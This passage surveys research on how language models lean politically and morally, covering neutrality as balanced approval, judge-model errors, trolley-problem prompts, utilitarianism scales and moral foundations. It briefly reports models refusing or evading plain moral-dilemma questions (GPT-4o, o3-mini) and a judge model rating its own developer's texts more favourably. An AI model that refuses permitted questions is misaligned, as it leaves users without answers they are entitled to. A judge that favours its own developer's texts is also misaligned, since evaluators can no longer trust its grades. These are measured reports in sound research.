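An answer can avoid any perceived slant by being useless. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a more demanding definition of neutrality. They ask how much people on each side of an issue approve of an answer, and look for the answer with *maximum equal approval*.

They first discard any answer if a different answer gets more approval from one side and no less from the other side. The remaining answers form the *Pareto frontier*, and the neutral answer is the one among them with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. A refusal that both sides rate at 0.3 has no gap, but they would discard it if both sides rated another answer at 0.6, so it would not count as neutral.

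The team chose 20 American issues on which people's positions depend on their values, such as abortion and gun control, and took 10 questions on each from Reddit posts. Five models answered in their default style. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a "balanced" answer, which consisted of a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. Each of 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

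| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The gap in approval between the two sides was 0.01 for both Grok's default answers and the balanced answers, so a test of equal approval alone would not distinguish them. But both sides liked the balanced answers better, and those answers were on the Pareto frontier for 85% of issues, compared with 5% for Grok's.

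On average, people rated balanced answers only about 0.06 points lower than answers that took their own side. The difference was much larger on some issues. Approval fell by 26% among conservatives on abortion, and by 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. The good ratings may not be due to balance alone, since the balanced answers also had a fixed, compact format. One participant praised an answer both for favouring neither viewpoint and for being "short and to the point".

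### Descriptions of political figures

Slant can also appear when the user has not asked about a political issue. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages, using plain prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They then showed each model its own description in a new conversation and asked it to rate the writer's probable opinion of the person from "very negative" to "very positive".

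The researchers also tagged each person by political cause, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each of the 61 tags. This let them compare models without deciding in advance what counts as neutral. American models working in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists than Chinese models working in Chinese. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The same model also gave different ratings in different languages, so some of this difference comes from the prompt's language rather than the developer.

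Among American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people with progressive causes and xAI's Grok the least, with the OpenAI and Anthropic models close to Grok. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) combined questionnaires with three measures of free text and found a similar order for models of about the same age. Of 20 chat models, two versions of Gemini 1.5 leaned furthest left, while an early Grok had the second-smallest lean. Readers in the Westwood study perceived almost the reverse, rating Google's models the least slanted and xAI's among the most.

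The tasks differed, and the model versions may have too. A model can write warmly about progressive politicians and still give both sides of an argument about school vouchers, so calling Gemini "the most left-wing model" or "the most neutral model" without naming the task is incomplete.

### Writing for a Swedish election

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, give the details of the Swedish election study described earlier. They paired each of the 107 policy proposals with each of the 77 writing tasks. For each pair, they asked for a text without stating a view, a text on why the proposal is a good idea, and a text on why it is a bad one. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the texts into five grades, from "only pro" (+2) to "only con" (−2), and put refusals in a separate category.

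The models nearly always argued the side the user requested. When the prompt stated no view, GPT wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, while Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour on 50 of them. No model wrote mostly against any proposal. The wording of the prompts may explain part of this tilt in favour. One example of a prompt with no stated view asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already invites an argument in favour.

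However, a habit of saying yes cannot explain how Grok differed from the other models. On introducing a third legal gender, 11 of Grok's 77 texts were only in favour, 1 was mostly in favour, 25 were neutral, 17 were mostly against, 20 were only against and 3 were refusals. Without the refusals, Grok's average is (22 + 1 − 17 − 40)/74, or −0.46, while the other models averaged +0.83. On repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, Grok scored +1.92 and the others +0.79. Grok's texts were more conservative than the others' on both proposals, which meant being against the first on average and in favour of the second.

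Bruinsma and colleagues then measured the average distance between each model's scores and the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, at 1.45 to 1.52 points, but none of the differences between parties remained significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. The coding gives each party a position of −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each proposal, never zero, so a model that wrote only neutral texts would appear closest to the party with the mildest positions, regardless of which proposals it supported.

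### When a moderate average hides strong positions

A model can score near the centre because it is moderate on every issue, or because strong left-wing positions on some issues cancel out strong right-wing positions on others. Aldahoul and colleagues looked for the second pattern in 43 models. They told the models to answer as a member of Congress, a Supreme Court justice or an ordinary voter, and compared their answers with real votes and survey responses. Most models were moderate compared with legislators, but every model was on the Democratic side when compared with voters.

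The results changed when the team analyzed each issue separately. Mistral Large, for example, was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. Across all combinations of model and issue, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. A single model can therefore hold strong opposing positions, but across the whole group these positions are far from cancelling out.

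Aldahoul and colleagues also measured consistency. They scored each of 46 survey answers as +1 if conservative and −1 if liberal, and calculated the variance for each model and each voter. The models averaged 0.60, close to strong partisans (0.61) and below the median voter (0.79). With scores of +1 and −1, the variance is always 1 − *m*², where *m* is the average score. A variance of 0.60 means that about 8 of the 46 answers go against the respondent's usual side, and 0.79 means about 12. Because the variance depends only on the average, it is the same whether those exceptions are scattered across issues or all concern policing. Evidence of strong positions on particular issues has to come from the answers on each issue.

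The ratings collected by Stray and colleagues show the same pattern in ordinary answers. Liberals approved of Grok's answers more on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, while conservatives approved more on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. These differences nearly cancel out, leaving an average gap of 0.01, but a user who asks only about deportation will still tend to get answers that conservatives like more than liberals do.

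A slant in ordinary answers does not necessarily change anyone's mind. In an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, voters who discussed an issue with a model that had no instruction to persuade them showed no detectable change in attitude. When the researchers told the model to argue for one side, attitudes moved more than 10 percentage points further than they did without that instruction.

### Errors that an AI judge adds

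People cannot read 148,000 essays, so most of these studies use a model as the judge. The judge may place the neutral point too far left or right, favour texts by its own developer's models, or misread the instructions.

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) puts models through role-play scenarios, such as a union drive at work, and scores the answers from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The researchers chose three judges with different leanings: Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judges agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) To check the scale's zero point, the researchers gave the judges three texts of known slant. The left-leaning text averaged +50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3, and the balanced one +15.5.

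Judges can therefore agree and still share an error. If +15.5 is the true neutral point, Claude's average of +24.8 in the main test is a lean of about 9 points to the left, and Grok's −7.8 is a lean of about 23 points to the right. The size of this correction is uncertain because it rests on one balanced text. But shifting every score by the same amount does not change the differences between models.

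Judges' favouritism towards their own texts affects comparisons. Amayuelas and colleagues had three models judge the same pairs of texts. Command A, from the Canadian company Cohere, rated its own texts as even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two judges did. The judges from Google and OpenAI showed no clear favouritism, but Google's rated 85.9% of pairs as even-handed overall, while OpenAI's rated 97.2% that way. The team read 12 of the disputed pairs and agreed with Google's judge on 11. In those 11, the model had typically written something for each side, but only one of the two texts argued its side as asked. OpenAI's judge had accepted any substantial text as compliance.

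Anthropic also compared graders and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgments, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. High agreement is less impressive when most pairs pass, because two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a reply that merely called the issue complex, while Claude marked the pair as uneven. Llama's low score may therefore depend partly on the choice of grader.

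Choosing a judge model with centrist views may not help much. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models as classifiers of political bias and reported no significant link between a model's own questionnaire position and its errors. A better check is to compare the judge with people. Bruinsma and colleagues have prepared 540 responses for two human coders, but the coding is unfinished, so the Swedish results still depend on one model's judgments. A model also can't replace the public yet, because AI cannot accurately predict how users will perceive an answer, as Hall told Harrison.

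Rozado measured slant without a judge by counting two-word phrases that one American party uses much more than the other in Congress, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "illegal immigrants" for Republicans. He checked the method on a million news articles from 48 outlets, where the counts correlated at 0.80 with an independent rating of each outlet's bias. Every chat model he tested, except one he had trained on right-wing text, wrote more like Democrats. This supports the finding of a left slant without relying on an AI's opinion. However, Rozado points out that Democratic phrases may just be more common in everyday English, which would bias the results.

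### Is neutrality itself political?

Buyl and colleagues, drawing on philosophers such as Antonio Gramsci and Chantal Mouffe, argue that neutrality is a cultural and ideological idea. Someone has to decide which issues count as open, which sides deserve a hearing and where the middle is. They warn that a government which enforces "neutrality" can use the word against views it dislikes, and they would rather have many models with different, openly described leanings. In Harrison's article, Hall raises the related worry that neutral answers may reinforce the status quo. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by a co-author of the Westwood study, makes the more practical complaint that the Trump administration demanded AI free of ideological bias without explaining how to define or measure it.

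Stray and colleagues reply that the purpose of neutrality is to earn trust. Mediators stay neutral so that both sides will trust them, and researchers can measure approval from both sides. They claim only that the public benefits from having some models that most people trust, not that every model should be neutral. This answers the charge that neutrality is undefined, but it means accepting that the neutral answer depends on who takes part in the survey. The neutral answer also shifts when opinion does, and people with a minority view outside the two chosen sides have no say in it. Some people also reject balance itself, such as the participant who wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

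The other main objection, which also came up with the Post's test, is that an accurate answer may look slanted. Hall accepts this, and says that facts and principles may sometimes have to outweigh perceptions of slant. Researchers usually address the problem by testing questions about values. Stray and colleagues, for instance, ask whether people favour carbon taxes, not whether the climate is changing. This makes it hard to dismiss the left slant in their results, or in the Westwood study, as mere accuracy, but it also means these studies reveal little about how models handle disputed facts.

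Arguments about values also rely on facts. A case for or against the death penalty, for example, will probably mention deterrence. This is a particular problem for paired prompts, because the grader compares the strength of the evidence in the two replies. If the evidence is stronger on one side, a model can get a perfect score only by overstating the weaker case or understating the stronger one. Some of the unevenness that Amayuelas and colleagues found on climate change may come from the evidence rather than the models. Stray and colleagues suggest that their measure should encourage accuracy, because opponents will not approve of an answer that gets its facts wrong. They have not yet tested this, and the measure could discourage accuracy if people also disapprove of answers that include facts they dislike.

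## Utilitarian and deontological leanings

Research on people suggests that a single scale from utilitarian to deontological is not enough to describe a model's moral leanings, because utilitarianism combines two attitudes that are separate in most people.

### The two parts of utilitarianism

*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) calls these attitudes impartial beneficence and instrumental harm. *Impartial beneficence* means giving everyone's welfare equal weight, including that of distant strangers, even when this requires great personal sacrifice. *Instrumental harm* means being willing to harm innocent people when this does more good overall. Classical utilitarians accept both.

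The philosopher Peter Singer is known for both. His arguments for giving to the distant poor helped inspire effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to help others. He has also defended the killing of some severely disabled infants, and in 2017 disability activists stopped him from speaking to an effective altruism club.

A person can accept either part of utilitarianism, impartial beneficence or instrumental harm, without the other. A woman who gives half her income to strangers abroad may still refuse to kill one person to save five, because she thinks some means are forbidden even for a good aim. An egoist may accept the killing but have no interest in helping the strangers. Kahane and colleagues found that the two attitudes were independent in the general public. People with more empathic concern scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental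 harm, while people with more psychopathic traits scored higher on instrumental harm. The two attitudes were closely associated only among moral philosophers.

The two attitudes also respond differently to reflection. Capraro, Everett and Earp (2019), in *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence*, told some people to rely on reason and others on emotion. In their first experiment, with 263 people, support for instrumental harm averaged 4.27 out of 7 in the reason group and 3.54 in the emotion group. Support for impartial beneficence was almost the same in both groups, at 4.02 and 4.14 respectively. If deliberation makes people "more utilitarian", it seems to do so only by raising their support for instrumental harm.

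### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

Capraro and colleagues measured both attitudes with the *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, which Kahane and colleagues had developed. Kahane's team started with 94 candidate statements, asked 11 moral philosophers to review them, and gave the 77 that remained to 960 people. They used factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, to cut the list to nine. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In paraphrase, the statements are:

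| Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|
| You must give up a leg if nothing else will save a stranger in an emergency. | Harming an innocent person is right if several others can't be helped without it. |
| People with two healthy kidneys should feel obliged to donate one. | Brief political oppression is justified if only that can secure people's happiness. |
| We should care equally about everyone on Earth, with no favouritism towards those close to us. | Torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would stop a bomb from killing hundreds. |
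| Failing to help is as wrong as doing harm. | Innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage so that more people live. |
| Keeping spare money is wrong if donating it would do a lot of good. | |

Each attitude's score is the average of its ratings. A model that gave 6 to every statement on the left and 2 to every statement on the right would score 6 on one attitude and 2 on the other. Averaging all nine ratings would give 4.2, which looks like indifference even though every rating was a 6 or a 2.

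Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) adapted the scale for language models in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*. They wrote six versions of the instructions, some with the order of the options or the numbering reversed, so that a model's preference for a particular number or position would tend to cancel out. Fifteen models answered each statement ten times under each version, which gave 540 answers per model. The models reasoned about each statement before rating it. The comparison figures for the public come from 282 people Kahane's team had surveyed.

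| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Falcon 7B | 5.84 | inconsistent |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 3.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.49 | inconsistent |
| Yi 6B | 5.37 | 3.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.78 | 3.03 |
| Yi 34B | 4.63 | inconsistent |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.21 | 2.11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
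| **General public** | **3.65** | **3.31** |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Falcon 40B | inconsistent | inconsistent |

"Inconsistent" means that the answers varied too widely for an average to be informative, by a cutoff that the team chose by eye.

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm. The evidence is better for the rejection of instrumental harm, where ten of the 11 models with usable scores scored below the public, though Mistral 7B was only slightly lower. High scores on impartial beneficence came mostly from small models. GPT-4 matched the public, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus scored below it. All these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results don't show how current models would score.

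A habit of agreeing can't explain the gap between the two columns, because agreement is the utilitarian answer to all nine statements and the habit would raise both scores. Gemini 1.0 Pro's scores of 5.82 and 1.65 must come from how it responds to the content of the statements. The team calls this pattern an "artificial moral compass" because it matches neither the public nor any school of philosophers in Kahane's data. The position is still coherent, much like that of the woman who gives away half her income but will not kill.

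Nine statements are very few, so the team had GPT-4 write more, of which 90 remained after three experts in utilitarianism reviewed them. Nine models answered the new statements. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the team could rule out a difference of more than one point from the original scores, which is a loose standard on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 had also used the original statements as examples, so the agreement shows only that the scores hold for similar statements.

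### What a "yes" to the trolley problem means

Most research on utilitarian judgment has used *sacrificial dilemmas*, in which harming one person would save several others. In the *trolley problem*, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and pulling a lever would divert it to a side track where it would kill one. In the *footbridge dilemma*, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large person off a bridge into its path. Researchers usually count endorsing either action as the utilitarian answer.

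Answering "yes" to the trolley problem is weak evidence of a utilitarian leaning, because many deontologists would also say yes. The doctrine of double effect, a traditional deontological principle, allows some harms as side effects but not as means. The death on the side track is a side effect, whereas the footbridge plan depends on using the person's body to stop the trolley. Pushing the person is therefore much harder to justify on deontological grounds.

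Kahane and colleagues object that even a "yes" to the footbridge dilemma may not reflect concern for everyone's welfare. The respondent gives up nothing and does not have to choose between a stranger and a friend. In their earlier research, people who favoured sacrifice were no more willing than others to donate to poor countries or to treat foreigners and compatriots alike, and on some measures they were less willing. Other studies have linked such answers to psychopathic traits. Kahane's team still accepts that the dilemmas measure attitudes to instrumental harm, which is one part of utilitarianism.

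### Process dissociation

A single yes-or-no score also can't show why a respondent won't push. The respondent may feel strongly about the rule against killing, or may care little about saving the larger number. *Process dissociation* is a method for estimating the two inclinations separately.

This method needs two kinds of dilemma. In an *incongruent* dilemma, such as killing one patient to save five, the benefit outweighs the harm, so maximising welfare means accepting the harm but following the moral rule means rejecting it. In a *congruent* dilemma, such as killing one patient to cure five headaches, the benefit is too small to outweigh a similar harm, so both principles require rejecting it.

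Let *U* be the probability that welfare decides the answer. If it does not, let *D* be the probability that the moral rule decides it. If neither does, the respondent accepts the harm. The chances of rejecting the harm are then:

- congruent dilemmas: *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*
- incongruent dilemmas: (1 − *U*)*D*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the utilitarian inclination *U*, which is the share of harms rejected in congruent dilemmas minus the share rejected in incongruent ones. The deontological inclination *D* is the share rejected in incongruent dilemmas divided by (1 − *U*).

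Suppose three models each answer ten dilemmas of each kind:

| Model | Rejects, congruent | Rejects, incongruent | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For model A, *U* is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and *D* is 0.6/0.7 = 0.86. Models A and B would get the same ordinary score because both accept the harm in four of the ten incongruent dilemmas, but both inclinations are stronger in A. Model C accepts the harm in every dilemma, so it would be perfectly utilitarian on an ordinary score, but its utilitarian inclination under process dissociation is zero.

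*D* is undefined for a perfect utilitarian, who rejects every congruent harm and no incongruent one, because *U* is then 1 and the formula for *D* divides by zero. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had to exclude five people for this reason in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. A model that answers very consistently could easily cause the same problem. *U* also doesn't measure impartial beneficence, since preferring five lives to one in an emergency demands no sacrifice from the respondent.

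Lyu and colleagues used the method on people, who discussed 20 dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o instructed to use either deontological or utilitarian reasoning. In their first experiment, with 124 participants, the deontological version raised only *D* and the utilitarian version raised only *U*. Both effects were still present two weeks later. In a second experiment, the deontological version also lowered *U*, so the two inclinations can change separately but do not always.

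A model that rejects every harmful act gets a *D* of 1, even if it simply prefers to do nothing. The CNI questionnaire addresses this by separately estimating sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a general preference for inaction. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) used it in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* to study how copies of a model behave in discussion. All six of their models accepted direct harm for the greater good more readily in groups than alone, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Earlier research attributed a similar shift in human groups to greater sensitivity to consequences. In some of the models the shift came from weaker sensitivity to norms, and in others from greater impartiality.

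### Does reasoning make models more utilitarian?

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* describes a test of ChatGPT two weeks after its release in 2022, which asked in several wordings whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked whether more capable models consistently took one side. They drew on the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory that utilitarian judgments in people come from deliberate reasoning and deontological ones from emotion.

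The study compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, an early OpenAI *reasoning model*, meaning one trained to work through a problem before answering. Each model received each dilemma 1,000 times. The trolley prompt named the problem without describing it, included the question "Should I pull the lever?", and required a yes or no and the number of deaths. The footbridge prompt had the same form.

| Answer | Trolley: GPT-4o | Trolley: o1-mini | Footbridge: GPT-4o | Footbridge: o1-mini |
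|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 41.5% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 40.1% |
| No | 30.7% | 0.0% | 89.0% | 19.4% |
| Evasive | 26.1% | 0.7% | 9.2% | 7.4% |
| Refused | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 33.1% |

Pfeffer and colleagues saw "clear evidence for a systematic shift in ethical stances" and asked whether models that are better at logic are more likely to use utilitarian reasoning. They acknowledged that they had tested only one wording and called for a much larger research programme.

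Himmelreich (2026) responded to that call in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so Himmelreich tested two later reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, and two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. The test used the original prompt and three main variants. One reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", one described the scenario in full, and one asked whether the act was "morally permissible". The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers out of 100 per cell and omits the reversed variant.

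| Model | Trolley: original | Trolley: described | Trolley: permissible | Footbridge: original | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

On the trolley problem, the difference between GPT-4o and the reasoning models disappeared when the prompt described the scenario or asked about permissibility. GPT-4o mini said yes every time under the original wording, even though it isn't a reasoning model. But its answers are weak evidence of a utilitarian leaning, because it still said yes 91% of the time in a control where "yes" meant leaving the lever alone. It may have associated the trolley problem with the word "yes".

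Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's low score to safety refusals, which the request for personal advice seems to trigger. In the 14 March test, GPT-4o evaded or refused the original prompt 69% of the time. Refusals were a large part of the gap between GPT-4o and o1-mini in the 2025 data, but plain "no" answers made up 30.7 of the 57.7 percentage points, slightly more than half. The wording also changed the answers GPT-4o gave when it did answer. In a variant with the question "Should *you* pull the lever?", GPT-4o hardly ever evaded, but it said no 59% of the time and yes only 38%.

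The wordings may not be equivalent either, because asking whether an act is permissible is different from asking whether to do it. A deontologist who accepts double effect could call pulling the lever permissible without recommending it. The fully described scenario is better evidence against the original finding, because it kept the question "Should I pull the lever?" and GPT-4o still answered "yes" 100% of the time.

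The same model also gave different results on different days. Himmelreich sent GPT-4o the original trolley prompt 1,000 times on 5 March 2026, and 30.3% of the answers were "yes". Nine days later, with the same prompt, settings and model version, the share was 14% of 100 answers. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand tries. In each quarter of the first session, the share was between 30.0% and 30.4%. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters or other parts of the system that delivers the answers. The cause remains unknown because Himmelreich had not recorded the code that OpenAI returns to identify the system's configuration. Using the same model version evidently does not guarantee that a later researcher will be testing the same system.

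The footbridge result held up better. When the prompt described the scenario, o3-mini said yes 71% of the time and o3 43%, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never did. Most of this difference was not visible with the original prompt, because o3-mini refused to answer it 86% of the time and o3 55%. However, when asked whether the act was permissible, o3 said yes only 9% of the time and GPT-4o mini 92%, more than either reasoning model. Himmelreich's suggestion that reasoning makes answers more robust to wording fits only the trolley problem, since o3-mini's share of "yes" answers on the footbridge ranged from 2% to 71% across wordings.

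The choice of o1-mini may also have exaggerated the original effect. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested OpenAI's models on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. The full o1 model behaved much like GPT-4o, while o1-mini had an extremely strong preference for saving the larger group. The results of a comparison based on o1-mini may therefore be due more to that particular model than to reasoning.

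### Turning reasoning on and off

GPT-4o and o3 differ in more than whether they reason before answering. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, kept the model fixed and changed only the setting that makes it reason first. Models from five developers judged 100 scenarios three times in "instant" mode and three times in "thinking" mode. The models also labelled their own reasoning as utilitarian, deontological or one of four other types. Madur took the majority answer in each mode and counted how often it differed between the two.

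| Model | Verdict changed | Label changed | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

Reasoning changed few verdicts, and Madur found no clear move towards utilitarianism. DeepSeek's utilitarian labels rose from 43% to 48%, but with three answers per scenario a shift that small could easily be noise. Even when the reasoning setting stayed the same, some models gave inconsistent verdicts on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and inconsistent labels on up to 22, so some of the changes in the table would probably have appeared anyway. The amount of reasoning also varied widely between models, with Qwen using about 80 times as many reasoning tokens as Claude.

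Madur also reports that thinking reduced disagreement between models on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed in instant mode. The average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten (p = 0.026), but this result would not be significant after correction for the study's many comparisons. The way Madur selected the scenarios could also explain the increase more simply. They were chosen because the models disagreed on them, so if some of that disagreement was due to chance, asking again in instant mode would also have produced more agreement.

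Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, likewise found that turning reasoning on made little difference. Their dilemmas set a moral rule, such as "do not kill" or "do not break the law", against a reason to break it. With reasoning off, 19 of 22 models usually followed the rule, and most developers' newer models did so more firmly than their older ones. Himmelreich, by contrast, describes a utilitarian "default" in models' answers to the trolley problem. The results are compatible because the trolley problem gives the number of lives at stake, while many of Sauter and Schirmer's scenarios are vague about the benefits of breaking the rule. Most models became more willing to break it when the scenarios spelled out those benefits.

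### The reasons behind a verdict

A model's verdict may match a moral theory that its stated reasoning didn't use. In one of Madur's trolley examples, GPT-5.5 approved of pulling the lever and labelled its answer utilitarian. But its explanation included a deontological consideration, that some other versions of the problem use the victim more directly as a means to an end.

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, therefore classified the reasons themselves. (*Consequentialism* judges acts by their results, and utilitarianism is its best-known form.) After reading about 100 answers, they drew up a list of 16 reasons, eight for each theory. Saving the most lives counts as consequentialist, for example, and protecting the vulnerable counts as deontological. Many models then decided whom a self-driving car should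 save in 640 dilemmas, and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the reasons in their answers. Its classifications matched human ones fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.82. (F1 combines the share of the judge's labels that were right with the share of the human labels that it found, and 1 is perfect.)

The study's main score is the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones. It averaged 0.05 (about 53% consequentialist reasons) when models reasoned before deciding, and 0.23 (about 62%) when they decided first and explained afterwards. Yet models that reasoned first were more likely to save the larger group. An auditor who read only the explanations given after a decision would overestimate how consequentialist the models' reasoning was, and one who looked only at decisions would miss the deontological reasons.

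Samway and colleagues also compared six reasoning models with their closest ordinary counterparts. Five of the six gave a larger share of consequentialist reasons, and the average difference was statistically significant (p = 0.041). This gives some support to Pfeffer and colleagues' hypothesis, but the two groups were prompted differently. The team told the ordinary models to think step by step, but asked the reasoning models only for a decision and classified the reasoning they produced on their own. Three of the six reasoning models were DeepSeek R1 or smaller models trained on its output, so the six results are not independent.

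The classification of reasons as consequentialist or deontological is debatable. The list counts rewarding someone's past contributions as consequentialist, although a past contribution is not a result of the choice. It counts valuing all lives equally as deontological, but giving everyone equal weight is central to utilitarianism. Models that gave this reason more often also tended to save the larger group more often. Classifying that reason as consequentialist instead would make the models look more consequentialist based on the same answers.

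## Moral foundations and their link to politics

Trolley problems and questions about donations concern harm and welfare, but people also make moral judgments about acts that hurt nobody, such as mocking one's own country abroad. *Moral foundations theory*, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues first developed to describe moral differences between cultures, covers this wider range. It groups moral intuitions into five sets, the *foundations*:

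- *care*: protecting the vulnerable from harm
- *fairness*: justice, rights and returning what one receives
- *loyalty*: standing by one's family, team or country
- *authority*: respect for superiors, institutions and tradition
- *purity*, or *sanctity*: avoiding what seems degrading or disgusting

Some later versions add *liberty*, a dislike of domination and coercion.

### How liberals and conservatives differ

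In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) call care and fairness the *individualizing* foundations, because they protect individuals, and the other three the *binding* foundations, because they hold groups together. In their first study, 1,613 adults rated how relevant considerations such as suffering or betrayal were to their moral judgments. Liberals rated care and fairness higher than conservatives did, and the binding foundations lower. Strong liberals rated care and fairness far above the other three, while strong conservatives rated all five about equally. These differences were a matter of degree, since people across the spectrum considered care and fairness very relevant.

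Two of the team's later studies matched its predictions less closely. In one, people said how much money they would need to break a taboo, such as kicking a dog in the head or renouncing their citizenship. Conservatives wanted much more than liberals to violate the binding foundations. But after the team adjusted for age, gender, education and religious attendance, conservatives were also slightly more reluctant to violate care and fairness, the reverse of the prediction. Graham and colleagues suspect that conservatives dislike trading any moral rule for a benefit, a deontological attitude, and that liberals are more used to weighing consequences.

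In the other study, the team counted words in 69 sermons from Unitarian churches, which are liberal, and 34 from Southern Baptist churches, which are conservative. The Unitarians used more words about groups and nations, which seemed to contradict the theory, but raters who read the words in context found that Unitarians often used them to reject group loyalty.

Most participants were volunteers on research websites, and in the first study liberals outnumbered conservatives by more than three to one. Graham and colleagues warn that "binding" does not mean "right-wing" everywhere. Communist movements have put the group before the individual, and libertarians on the right prize individual freedom.

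### Three instruments

Researchers have three main ways to score the foundations. The second and third sample items below are paraphrases.

| Instrument | Sample item | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-30) | "Whether or not someone was denied his or her rights" (fairness) | 0 to 5, for relevance or agreement |
| Its successor (MFQ-2), 36 items | The world would be better if everyone earned the same (equality) | 1 to 5, for how well it describes the respondent |
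| Moral Foundations Vignettes | An employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year (loyalty) | 0 to 4, for how wrong the act is |

The MFQ-30 has six items for each foundation. Half ask how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong, and half ask for agreement with a moral statement. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) describes the usual scoring, which averages the six ratings. On a scale from 0 to 5, a model that rates the loyalty items 2, 3, 1, 2, 4 and 3 gets 2.5 for loyalty. Some studies instead number the options from 1 to 6 and add up the ratings, so the same answers give 21.

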